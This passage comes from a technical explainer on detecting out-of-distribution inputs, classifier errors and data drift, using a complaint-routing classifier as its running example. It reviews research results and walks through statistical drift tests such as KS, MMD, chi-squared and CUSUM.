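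The opposite risk is missing an error, as could happen with the word "settlement" from the previous section. An encoder that has learned to associate the word with debt collection will probably place the complaint about the data breach close to real debt-collection complaints. The complaint's Mahalanobis distance under the fine-tuned encoder would then be small and the router's confidence high, so neither score would flag the error.

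### Eight scores on one classifier

Also in 2023, *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* compared eight scores that don't require retraining the classifier, all on fine-tuned RoBERTa. The best two were kNN and ViM, which combines the text's vector with its logits. With a classifier trained on seven classes of HuffPost headlines, kNN had an AUROC of 0.801 on headlines from ten other classes, compared with 0.742 for maximum probability and 0.776 for energy. On Twitter posts, kNN had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.748 for maximum probability.

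ViM was better than kNN at detecting new topics in 20 Newsgroups, but less reliable when the length of the texts changed. With a classifier trained on headlines, which average ten words, ViM had an AUROC of 0.906 on full-length IMDB reviews, compared with 0.966 for maximum probability and 0.998 for kNN. This makes kNN the safer choice if customers may start to write longer or shorter messages.

The benchmark also replaced headlines with random words from other headlines in the same class. A person would recognize the result as nonsense, but kNN distinguished it from real headlines with an AUROC of only 0.676, and no other score did better. These scores evidently depend much more on which words occur than on how they fit together. That could be a weakness over time, since the new construction around a familiar word may be the only sign that its meaning has changed.

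### When averaging hides the unusual part

Pooling by averaging can erase the evidence that a text is unusual. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give an example with two tokens per text and two numbers per token. In every normal text, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In every OOD text, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). All the texts average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them, even though their individual tokens differ.

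Their method starts from the fact that the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over directions. For each direction w, it takes the gap between the text and the training data along w and squares it. *AP-OOD* replaces the plain average of the token vectors z₁, z₂, … with a weighted one, in which token s gets the weight

exp(β w · z_s) / [exp(β w · z₁) + exp(β w · z₂) + …]

Tokens whose vectors point along w get more weight, and training on normal texts sets the directions. The same weighting applies to the training data. When β = 0, all tokens count equally. If there are also as many directions as the vector has dimensions, the formula reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

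The test used a model that summarises BBC news articles. The closest OOD data were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the BBC articles, the detector with Mahalanobis distance missed 92.2% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, kNN missed 99.4% and *AP-OOD* missed 12.9%. On Reddit posts, the miss rates fell to 2.4%, 51.3% and 0%, respectively.

The result for a second news source is encouraging because averages fail on small differences like this. But the task was summarisation, and Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the method detected articles from another source, not whether it detected bad summaries. A method more sensitive to single tokens may also flag more harmless novelties, such as a new bank's name in an otherwise ordinary complaint. It should help most with long texts in which one new phrase determines the correct label.

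### Toxic text as a test of novelty

Some developers use novelty scores to find harmful text, on the theory that anything unlike normal use is suspect. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) treated about 40,000 harmless prompts as in-distribution and texts from six toxicity and hate-speech datasets as OOD, then applied several older detectors to vectors from a recent embedding model. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a general background distribution from the usual Mahalanobis distance, had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.65. When it caught 95% of the toxic texts, it also flagged 97% to 98% of the harmless ones. NNGuide, which adjusts a confidence score by similarity to the nearest training examples, had AUROCs of 0.25 to 0.61 and flagged at least 96% of the harmless texts at the same detection rate.

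These figures measure false alarms on normal texts, whereas the miss rates above measure OOD texts that got through. At false alarm rates near 100%, an operator would abstain on almost everything. Distance scores can still work well, however. In a separate comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.944 with plain Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 with ordinary distance. Performance evidently depends heavily on the details of the score and the data.

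Their own method, T3, embeds each text with three models. For each model, it computes four numbers that describe how the text and the safe texts fall within one another's neighbourhoods. It then fits a density model to these 12 numbers on safe data. The better of its two versions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 and flagged between 2% and 19% of harmless prompts at 95% detection. Two of the four numbers depend on the other texts in the test batch, so the same message could get a different score in a different batch.

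The data may also partly explain the strong results. The harmless texts were instructions for an AI assistant, while many of the toxic ones were posts and comments, so a detector could separate them partly by source. Ganguly and colleagues also tested safe and harmful texts from the same source, hh-rlhf, a dataset of paired responses from AI assistants. They trained on the preferred responses and treated the rejected ones as OOD, and no method did significantly better than chance. The preferred and rejected responses were often nearly identical, and some of the preferred ones contained profanity. A text router would have the same problem with errors that look like its training data.

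### What carries over to change over months

None of these experiments splits its data by date, although the HuffPost headlines run from 2012 to 2022 and would allow it. Accuracy on headlines from the same site fell 9 points in Wild-Time's time-ordered test, so there would be real errors to detect. The closest substitutes are the tests that hold out HuffPost classes, which change the topics but keep the source and style the same. The best AUROC there was 0.925, which Uppaal and colleagues got with kNN on the fine-tuned encoder. The BBC and CNN test resembles a modest change of style within one genre. The tests that compare film reviews with forum posts, or harmless prompts with hate speech, don't resemble the changes a complaint router sees from one year to the next.

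Even the held-out classes model gradual change imperfectly. They appear all at once, and because the router was never trained on them, every example detected from them is also a caught error. In a real stream, new topics arrive a few at a time among many familiar complaints that the router still labels correctly.

The AUROC for telling next year's complaints from this year's also depends on how many complaints change and by how much. Suppose 10% of next year's complaints concern something entirely new and the rest are like this year's. A detector that ranked every new-topic complaint above all the others would have an AUROC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If instead the wording of all complaints drifted slightly, so that a normal distribution of scores moved up by a quarter of its standard deviation, the AUROC would be about 0.57. The first detector would catch every error caused by the new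 topic, while the second might catch no errors despite its higher AUROC, because slightly unusual wording need not make a label wrong.

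## Checking that a score finds errors, and training one that does

A score that finds novel texts can still miss errors, as with the familiar-looking debt-collection complaint in the first section. An operator can find out how many errors the score misses only by testing it on labelled texts. A developer can also use labelled errors to train a detector directly.

### How novelty and error come apart

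Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 complaints concern medical debts that appear on a credit report. The router labels all 50 as debt collection, which is correct, and mislabels 80 other complaints. Then the company decides that its credit reporting department should handle these medical debts. The router and the incoming texts don't change, so each complaint gets the same label and scores as before. If the threshold flagged 200 complaints before the decision, it still flags 200, but errors have risen from 80 to 130.

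This is the concept shift described in the first section. Every score in the last two sections is a function s(x, f) of the text x and a frozen classifier f, so its distribution depends only on p(x), and neither access to the classifier nor more unlabelled text will reveal the shift. The flagged complaints may, by luck, include some of the 50 new errors if the router had low confidence on medical debts. To detect the shift, the operator needs other information, such as recent labels or the memo announcing the decision.

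A new topic can have the opposite effect. During the pandemic, a customer might write, "My lender paused my payments, but the bureau shows them as missed." A router trained on data from before 2020 has no examples of complaints about paused payments, but the word "bureau" may be enough for it to choose the correct label, "credit reporting." Abstaining on such complaints would discard correct answers, as it did with the slangy messages in the first section.

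### The objection to detecting novelty with a classifier

Li and colleagues argue that scores taken from a classifier are unreliable even for detecting novelty. A classifier learns the features that separate its own labels, so a network that distinguishes cars from trucks may not learn anything that sets a dog apart from both. A distance score measures how far an input's vector is from the training vectors, and a confidence score measures how undecided the classifier is between the labels it knows. Neither score is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. Most of their evidence comes from images.

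To test distance scores, they took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and three sets of OOD images. For each combination they trained an oracle, a linear classifier that separates the network's vectors for ID images from those for OOD images. A real detector is built without access to the OOD images, so they treated the oracle's AUROC on held-out images as the upper limit for any distance score. The oracle still made mistakes on photographs from categories outside the 1,000. In a later comparison of 12 networks, even the largest, trained on images from across the internet, fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

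They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong. The oracle is limited to a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate some of the images it confuses. But a smaller experiment shows the underlying problem clearly. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified those three with 95% accuracy, but its vectors for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its vectors for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

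Distance scores also fell well short of the oracle. Li and colleagues found the directions in which the ID and OOD vectors together varied most, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, because the remaining directions had only added noise. However, the directions that worked best for one set of OOD images made detection worse on the others, so a developer would have to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing them. For a complaint router, the directions that reveal slang probably differ from those that reveal a new financial product.

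Confidence scores were low for some in-distribution (ID) images and high for some OOD images. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right, and the networks gave them low confidence. The AUROC for telling these photographs from OOD images was only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which are OOD, had about the same confidence as ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, maximum probability missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images.

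Their one test on text used the language model BART, fine-tuned on MNLI, the inference dataset from earlier sections. At the same kind of threshold, maximum probability, largest logit, entropy and energy each missed 95% to 96% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, and 83% to 88% of those from QNLI, which come from questions about Wikipedia articles.

Li and colleagues also tried the usual remedies:

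- **Ensembles and related methods** get worse at detecting OOD inputs as the ID data grow, because more training data makes the classifiers agree more, even on OOD inputs.
- **Outlier exposure** trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of OOD examples. It improved detection of most new classes, but cost more than 10% in accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.
- **An extra "anything else" label** worked only for OOD inputs similar to the examples used in training. A network that had learned cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", alongside the classes keyboard and porcupine, could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

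Likelihood scores such as perplexity have a related weakness. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD depend on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of the training data estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD numbers from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the ID numbers has mean 0 and assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A wrong model, with its mean far below zero, assigns lower likelihoods to larger numbers and reaches 0.92. So a language model that fits last year's complaints better is not necessarily better at detecting this year's.

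### What changes if the aim is to find errors

Much of this objection doesn't apply if the operator wants to find errors rather than novelty. A photograph that fits several labels is more likely to get a wrong one, so an error detector should flag it even though it is in-distribution. The detector should not flag an unfamiliar input that the classifier labels correctly.

Hossain and colleagues found that maximum probability caught many of the errors that a BERT classifier trained on MNLI made on SNLI. The earlier SNLI result used BART, a different model, but the two results suggest that the same kind of score can miss nearly every text from a new source and still find many of the classifier's errors on those texts.

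Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, rejected outlier detection as a basis for abstaining for the same reason. They argue that flagging every unfamiliar question would be too conservative, because question-answering models often get a fair share of them right. Li and colleagues nearly agree. They advise developers to choose between detecting a shift and coping with it, and suggest that many applications need the latter.

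But the reply does not help with confident errors. If a network confidently labels a dog as a cat and gives it a typical cat vector, both kinds of score miss the error, as they could with the "settlement" complaint. The medical debts are harder still, because even a perfect novelty score would miss those errors.

Novelty can still help detect errors. Kamath and colleagues found that their model was overconfident on unfamiliar questions relative to familiar ones, so a single confidence threshold let through too many of the unfamiliar ones. Suppose that, at a confidence of 0.9, the router is right about 92% of familiar complaints but only 75% of unfamiliar ones. An error detector should rank the unfamiliar ones as more likely to be wrong. Novelty improves the ranking here only because somebody has checked enough labels to know how much accuracy falls on unfamiliar complaints.

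### The distance from an ideal ranking

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* measures how far a score falls short of a perfect one. If a classifier has accuracy a and a perfect score ranks every correct answer above every error, its accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

The selective classification gap is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. A router with 84% accuracy could ideally answer 72% of complaints without error. If 7.5% of its answers are wrong at that coverage, as in the example of reporting by period, the gap is 7.5 points. At 90% coverage the ideal is 0.84 / 0.90, or 93.3%, because the router must answer some complaints that it gets wrong.

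The paper attributes the gap to ambiguous or mislabelled texts, a classifier that may be too simple, random variation from a small test set, ranking error, and a remainder that includes distribution shift and imperfect training. Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the system answers the wrong texts. To calculate it, one would average the classifier's chance of being right over the share c of texts it is most likely to get right, then subtract the same average over the texts the system actually answers.

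The researchers tested shift on three kinds of data, none of them text: two-dimensional toy data that they sheared, rotated or moved; photographs with increasingly severe corruption; and tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. The gap widened as the shift grew, and the paper concludes that classifiers became confidently wrong.

A widening gap does not prove that the ranking has got worse, though. In the formula for AUGRC given earlier, the part caused by imperfect ranking is

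(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a)

With an error AUROC of 0.85, the part of AUGRC due to imperfect ranking is 0.011 at 92% accuracy and 0.020 at 84%. It nearly doubles although the score separates errors from correct answers equally well. AUGRC uses generalised risk rather than accuracy, but the accuracy gap also widens as errors increase, because an imperfect ranking misses more of them. When an operator sees the gap widen, comparing the error AUROC of each period shows whether the score itself has got worse.

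### A separate signal for outdated facts

Large language models may contain a signal that an answer is outdated, even when their confidence does not show it. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. For example, when asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, a Llama 2 model with training data up to September 2022 named Thomas Tuchel, who had already left. The dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts and includes the dates of each person's or owner's tenure.

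Elbadry and colleagues labelled a fact as outdated if the right answer had changed since the model's training cutoff. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict this label from the model's internal vector at the start of its answer, and tested it on held-out facts. Outdated facts cluster in later years, so a probe could do well from the year in the question alone. To limit this, they used only questions about years after the cutoff. The probe's AUROC was then between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. Existing methods based on token probabilities, repeated sampling or probes for truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

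They also trained probes for correctness and uncertainty. The outdatedness probe's weights were nearly perpendicular to those of both, with absolute cosines of at most 0.136. When they removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the vectors and retrained the outdatedness probe, its AUROC changed by at most 0.001.

Confidence helps somewhat to distinguish outdated answers from correct ones. The near-chance results are for separating changed facts from unchanged ones. The models also gave many wrong answers about unchanged facts, so a wrong answer was a poor clue that a fact had changed. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 when the model named a past office-holder for a fact that had since changed, and 2.93 when it named someone who had never held the post. The model was more confident in about 31% of the outdated names than in the median correct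 answer, compared with the 50% expected if confidence carried no signal. A threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy still let 55% of the outdated names through.

The result does not necessarily contradict the argument about medical debts, even though a probe on a frozen model apparently detects what has changed since the model was trained. The probe learned from labels that record what happened after the cutoff, so it may have learned which kinds of stored fact were due for a change, such as the name of a coach who had already been in the job for several years.

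Elbadry and colleagues tested whether the question alone could explain the probe's scores. They gave two models identical questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs, and the older model's probe scored higher in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. However, each model had its own probe, trained on labels for its own cutoff, so the difference may come partly from the probes. Some comparisons also used 985 questions, more than there were in the fifth of the dataset held out for testing, so they seem to include facts that the probes had seen in training.

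For a router, the equivalent would be a probe trained on complaints whose correct label had changed, and someone would first have to find and label those complaints.

### Training a detector on known mistakes

A more general approach is to train a second model to predict whether the classifier's label is wrong. This also tests the confidence score. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* points out that if a second model can find errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking by confidence can be improved, and that if no such model can, the ranking is close to the best possible.

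Kamath and colleagues built a detector of this kind, which they call a calibrator. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from another dataset, such as one of news or trivia questions. They trained the calibrator on 1,600 held-out SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third dataset, each labeled with whether BERT had answered it correctly. The calibrator is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It takes seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five largest probabilities.

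The table gives the share of questions the system could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80% or 90%, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets.

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum probability** | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| **Maximum probability, BERT also trained on the third dataset** | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| **Calibrator trained on SQuAD errors only** | 53.7% | 26.7% |
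| **Calibrator trained on errors from both datasets** | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| **Average probability over 30 dropout runs** | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| **Perfect ranking** | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the calibrator's coverage was 7.8 points higher than maximum probability's. Training on SQuAD errors alone accounted for 5.4 of those points, and adding errors from the third dataset accounted for the other 2.4, even though the test questions came from yet another source. Training BERT on the same extra questions gave less coverage than training the calibrator on them. Most of the gap to a perfect ranking remained, and averaging 30 dropout runs did slightly better than the calibrator without any labelled errors. Varshney and colleagues found much smaller gains from dropout on their tasks, so a developer should test it before committing to 30 runs per text.

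### A monthly test on investors' posts

Kamath and colleagues changed the source of the questions, not their date. Guo, Hu and Yang (2023), in *Predict the Future from the Past?*, trained an error detector on dated text. They collected 418,893 posts from 2014 to 2016 on StockTwits, a social network for investors. Users had tagged their own posts as bullish (expecting prices to rise) or bearish (expecting them to fall), and the classifier had to predict the tag.

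They split the posts into 36 monthly sets. For each month, they trained a classifier on data up to that month, then tested it on held-out posts from the same month and on posts from the next. They compared three ways of training. The figures are for BERT, averaged over 35 pairs of months, and F1 is the average for the two tags.

| Training | F1, same month | F1, next month | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
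| **New model on all posts to date** | 67.4 | 66.2 | 1.2 |
| **New model on the latest month** | 72.5 | 67.8 | 4.7 |
| **Previous month's model, updated on the latest month** | 79.1 | 75.8 | 3.3 |

The model trained on all past posts had the smallest drop in performance but was the worst on next month's posts. As in Holzinger and Colletti's experiments, choosing the model with the smallest drop would have meant choosing a less accurate classifier. Updating the previous model worked best, and its performance dropped mainly on the rarer bearish posts, where F1 fell from 65.1 to 59.5.

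F1 probably fell partly because words changed their associations. The share of bullish posts among those mentioning Apple or Tesla varied from month to month, broadly in line with each company's share price. Guo and colleagues measured how much each word's mix of tags changed from one month to the next, then averaged these changes across words, weighted by how common each word was. F1 tended to fall more in months with larger changes, with a rank correlation of 0.385 for BERT. A simple word-count classifier gave some of its largest weights to company names such as Caterpillar and Kellogg, which express no sentiment.

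Their remedy starts with a detector, which they trained as follows:

1. Take a post from month j that month j's own classifier tags correctly.
2. Run an earlier classifier, from month i, on the same post.
3. Mark the post 1 if the earlier classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right.
4. Train a small two-layer network to predict this mark from the earlier classifier's vector for the post, without changing the classifier itself.

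Posts marked 1 are called "out-of-distribution", but the mark depends only on whether the classifier was wrong, so this is an error detector. One network is used for every month's classifier. It was trained on posts up to June 2015, no more than three months ahead of the classifier in question, and tested on posts from the following 18 months.

When the detector flags a post, the system replaces the current classifier's answer with a weighted combination of the answers from the three latest monthly classifiers:

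prediction = α₀ M_t(x) + α₁ M_{t−1}(x) + α₂ M_{t−2}(x) + ε

Here M_t is the current classifier. A linear regression on the earlier data determines the weights α and the error term ε. The idea comes from autoregressive models, which forecast a series from its own recent values.

### What the detector caught

For BERT, the detector had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.23. It caught 86% of the errors in the test, but only 23% of its flags were errors. It also passed 80% of the posts that the classifier had tagged correctly. Together these figures determine the number of errors E in every 1,000 posts:

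0.86 E / [0.86 E + 0.20 × (1,000 − E)] = 0.23

which gives an E of about 65.

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 56 | 187 | 243 |
| **Not flagged** | 9 | 748 | 757 |
| **Total** | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Flagging 243 posts at random would have caught about 16 errors, so the detector learned something useful. Treated as a score with only two values, it has an error AUROC of 0.5 + (0.86 − 0.20)/2, or 0.83. Abstaining on every flagged post would cut the error rate on answered posts from 6.5% to 1.2%, but it would also withhold 187 correct answers. Because there are only two tags, an operator could instead reverse the tag on every flagged post, but that would correct 56 errors and create 187 new ones.

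The combined answers improved the results only slightly. BERT's F1 on the next month's posts rose from 78.07 to 78.70, which reduced the loss from 2.05 points to 1.42. The loss fell from 1.62 to 1.26 for RoBERTa and from 2.01 to 1.36 for FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text. FinBERT's detector had a recall of 0.91, higher than BERT's, but a precision of only 0.15. Two alternatives changed the training data, one by masking unstable words and the other by adding posts with key words replaced by their opposites. Both lowered F1 on the next month's posts for all three models. The fallback may have limited the gain as much as the detector did, since the current classifier contributes to the combined answer and the older ones probably share many of its mistakes.

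The 65 errors also leave out every post that the later classifier got wrong. For two tags, the published F1 scores allow a rough estimate of how many errors this hides. Each tag's number of correct answers, divided by the total number of errors, equals F1 / [2(1 − F1)], so

error rate = 1 / [1 + F₁ / (2(1 − F₁)) + F₂ / (2(1 − F₂))]

where F₁ and F₂ are the F1 scores for bullish and bearish posts. BERT's scores on the next month, 0.921 and 0.595, imply that it mislabelled about 132 of every 1,000 posts. Its scores on the same month, 0.931 and 0.651, imply about 115. If the later classifier is wrong about 115 posts, then 885 remain for the detector's test, and 6.5% of those is about 58 errors. The other 74 or so errors were never in the test. This combines averages over different months, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but probably more than half of the errors that users would have seen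 are missing from the recall of 0.86.

Excluding posts that even a fresh classifier gets wrong makes sense if the aim is to isolate errors caused by time, since those posts may be ambiguous or wrongly tagged. But an operator who wants to abstain on likely errors has to count them too.

Guo and colleagues did not compare their detector with BERT's own confidence. Maximum probability needs no training and might have caught as many errors with the same number of flags. They also report precision and recall at one threshold rather than an error AUROC. Kamath and colleagues did compare a trained detector with confidence, but not on timestamped text. Together, the two studies make a trained detector worth trying, but they do not establish whether it beats maximum probability over time.

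### Building and checking one for the router

A developer could combine the two designs. Suppose the router's training data end in 2018. The developer runs the router on a random sample of complaints from 2019, has clerks label them, and marks each of the router's labels right or wrong. The sample should include complaints that a newer router would also get wrong. The detector then learns from these marks and from marks on 2018 complaints kept out of the router's training. Complaints that the router trained on would be a poor substitute for the held-out ones, because the router has learned most of their labels and so makes unusually few mistakes on them.

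The detector's inputs affect how well it works on later periods. The seven numbers used by Kamath and colleagues describe length and confidence rather than subject, which may be why training on errors from one dataset helped detect errors on another. A detector that takes the router's whole vector as input, like the one for StockTwits, can also learn which subjects the router often gets wrong. This gives it more information while those subjects remain difficult, but could mislead it once they change. With only 100 or 200 marked errors, it is safer to use a few numbers, such as the largest probabilities, the length, and the distances under the original and fine-tuned encoders.

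The test should use complaints from 2020, which neither the router nor the detector has seen. The developer compares the detector with maximum probability on the same complaints, by error AUROC and by selective risk at the coverage the operator needs. If the detector is no better, maximum probability is preferable because it is simpler. If the detector is better only in 2019, it has probably learned mistakes specific to that year.

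A detector trained in this way is also frozen, so if the company reassigns the medical debts in 2021, a detector trained on errors from 2019 will give those complaints the same scores as before. Only newly labelled complaints can change that, and collecting enough of the affected ones may take a while. If these make up 1% of all complaints, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them. A clerk may notice the pattern from ten errors and write a rule for it, but ten are few for a network to learn from.

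## Recognising that a whole period has drifted

The scores described so far each apply to a single text. An operator can also pool the scores or labels of many texts and test whether the batch differs from the training period. Such a test can detect changes too small to see in any single text. However, an alarm applies to the whole period, and most of its labels may still be right.

### Why a batch reveals more than a single text

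Suppose 10% of the complaints from the router's training period had a confidence below 0.6. One new complaint with a confidence of 0.55 is therefore unremarkable. But among 200 new complaints, the operator would expect about 20 below 0.6, give or take 4, so 40 would be strong evidence of a change.

Pooling also makes slight drift visible. In an earlier example, every complaint's novelty score rose by a quarter of a standard deviation, and the AUROC for telling new complaints from old ones was only 0.57. The average of 400 scores varies only a twentieth as much as a single score, so the same rise moves the average by five standard errors.

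### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples come from the same distribution. The reference sample should be held-out complaints from the training period.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of single numbers, such as confidence scores. If F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

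D = max over s of |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

Suppose the gap is widest at a confidence of 0.8, with 20% of old complaints and 35% of new ones scoring 0.8 or lower, so D is 0.15. For samples of size n and m, the 5% critical value is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). With 1,000 old complaints, the critical value is 0.20 for 50 new ones and 0.14 for 100, so a gap of 0.15 counts as drift in a batch of 100 but not in a batch of 50.

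To test vectors of 768 numbers, the operator can run a KS test on each number and divide the significance level by 768 (the Bonferroni correction). *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) warns that this misses drift that affects only the correlations between the numbers. For example, suppose each text is represented by two numbers. Old texts lie at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and new texts at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with the two positions in each period equally common. Each number is then equally likely to be 1 or −1 in both periods, so neither KS test can detect the change.

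A kernel two-sample test compares whole vectors. A kernel converts the distance d between two vectors into a similarity, for example exp(−d²/4), which is 1 for identical vectors. The test statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity among old texts + average similarity among new texts − 2 × average similarity between old and new texts

In the example, two texts from the same period are either identical or √8 apart, with an average similarity of 0.57. Texts from different periods are always 2 apart, with a similarity of 0.37. MMD² is therefore about 0.40, but would be close to zero without drift. To get a p-value, the operator shuffles the texts between the two samples many times and counts how often MMD² is at least as large as the original value.

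Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on images of handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the image sets, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of one class. The table shows how often each test detected the change.

| Test | 50 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KS on each softmax probability** | 47% | 70% | 79% |
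| **Kernel test on compressed images** | 40% | 61% | not run |
| **Chi-squared on predicted labels** | 12% | 46% | 57% |

The KS test on the classifier's own probabilities did best overall, which is convenient because a deployed classifier already computes them. But when only 10% of the images had changed, it needed 1,000 new images to detect the change about half the time. A new topic in 10% of complaints could similarly go unnoticed for a while.

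A test can also signal drift when nothing has changed. In *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction*, Sodar and Sekseria (2023) compared a reference set of news articles without sports to test samples with different shares of sports articles. With vectors based on word frequencies, the kernel test signalled drift even when the test samples contained no sports articles. Before relying on a test, an operator should run it on several held-out samples from the training period and check how often it signals drift.

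### Counting predicted labels

The chi-squared test compares the number of times the router predicts each label with the number expected from a reference. Suppose that on held-out complaints from the training period, the router predicts debt collection 70% of the time, credit reporting 20% and credit card 10%. In a window of 50 new complaints, the expected counts are 35, 10 and 5, but the router predicts 25, 15 and 10. Then

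χ² = (25 − 35)²/35 + (15 − 10)²/10 + (10 − 5)²/5 ≈ 10.4

With three labels the 5% critical value is 5.99, so the test raises an alarm.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, explain why counts of predicted labels can reveal a change in the correct ones. Under label shift, the texts within each category stay the same, so a frozen classifier confuses the categories at the same rates as before. Hence

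new share predicted as i = sum over j of (old rate of predicting i when j is correct) × (new share of j)

The operator can estimate the old rates from labelled complaints and then solve these equations for the new shares. Suppose there are two categories, and the router predicts "credit reporting" for 90% of credit reporting complaints and 20% of all others. If it now predicts that label for 76% of complaints, the true share q satisfies 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.76, so q is 80%. Lipton and colleagues call this method black-box shift estimation because it needs only the classifier's predictions. The method works only if the matrix of rates is invertible, which it is not if the classifier cannot distinguish two of the categories at all.

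The estimate is wrong if the texts within a category have changed or a new category has appeared. For example, if the router labelled complaints about pandemic relief cards as credit card complaints, they would show up in the estimate as growth in ordinary credit card complaints. The test would still correctly raise an alarm, but the operator would misunderstand the cause.

The chi-squared test did poorly on the altered images, probably because most of the alterations changed how the images looked rather than how often each class occurred. It can be much better at detecting changes in label shares. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *SHIFT-JEV* that it caught 95% to 99% of the shifts of this kind that detectors based on confidence and embeddings missed. An operator should therefore monitor both confidence and label counts.

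### Delay and false alarms in a stream

The tests above compare fixed batches, but complaints arrive one after another. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, updates its evidence after every text. Let z_t be the suspicion score of text t, minus the average score in the training period and divided by the standard deviation there. Starting from zero, the operator computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − a)

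and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. With an allowance a of 0.25, the scores 1.2, −0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 give sums of 0.95, 0.30, 0.95 and 2.20. Without drift, the average step is −0.25, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. If scores rise by half a standard deviation, the average step becomes +0.25 and the sum climbs towards the threshold.

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. For independent, normally distributed scores, a standard approximation gives these averages:

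| Threshold h | Texts until a false alarm | Texts until a rise of half a standard deviation is detected |
|---|---|---|
| **8** | about 740 | about 29 |
| **12** | about 5,700 | about 45 |

Here, accepting a delay of 16 more texts makes false alarms almost eight times rarer. Confidence scores are rarely normally distributed, so the operator should check the false-alarm rate on real scores from the training period.

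Repeated tests on separate windows have the same problem. An operator who runs a 5% test every week has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year without drift. Dividing the 5% by 52 reduces the yearly probability to about 5% but raises the critical value for three labels from 5.99 to 13.9. The window of 50 predictions, with its chi-squared of 10.4, would then no longer trigger an alarm. With 100 predictions in the same proportions, chi-squared would be 20.7, which would trigger one, but the predictions would take twice as long to collect. A long window also responds slowly to a sudden change, because at first most of its texts are from before the change.

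If the window moves forward one text at a time, consecutive tests share nearly all their data. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, show that the usual thresholds can then make false alarms orders of magnitude rarer than intended, which also makes detection much slower. They instead simulate many streams from the reference data and set the threshold at each step so that the test statistic exceeds it in a fixed share of the streams without an earlier alarm.

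The method assumes that texts are independent. Real complaints come in bursts, for example after a data breach, so the operator should also replay past months in their original order. The reference should stay fixed at the training period, because slow drift might never trigger an alarm if each month were compared only with the month before.

### When the overall measure stays quiet

A test on all texts can miss a change in a small but important group. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on earlier reader comments from the Civil Comments dataset and monitored it on 6,500 comments from 2017. Their measure of global drift compares how often short character sequences occur. Other monitors track the classifier's output or attacks on people's identity, such as their religion.

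| Monitor | Value | Threshold | Alarm | Needs human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global text drift** | 0.078 | 0.30 | No | No |
| **Change in average entropy** | +0.007 | 0.03 | No | No |
| **Change in average predicted toxicity** | −0.001 | 0.03 | No | No |
| **Change in share of identity attacks** | +0.033 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| **Change in average identity-attack score** | +0.031 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
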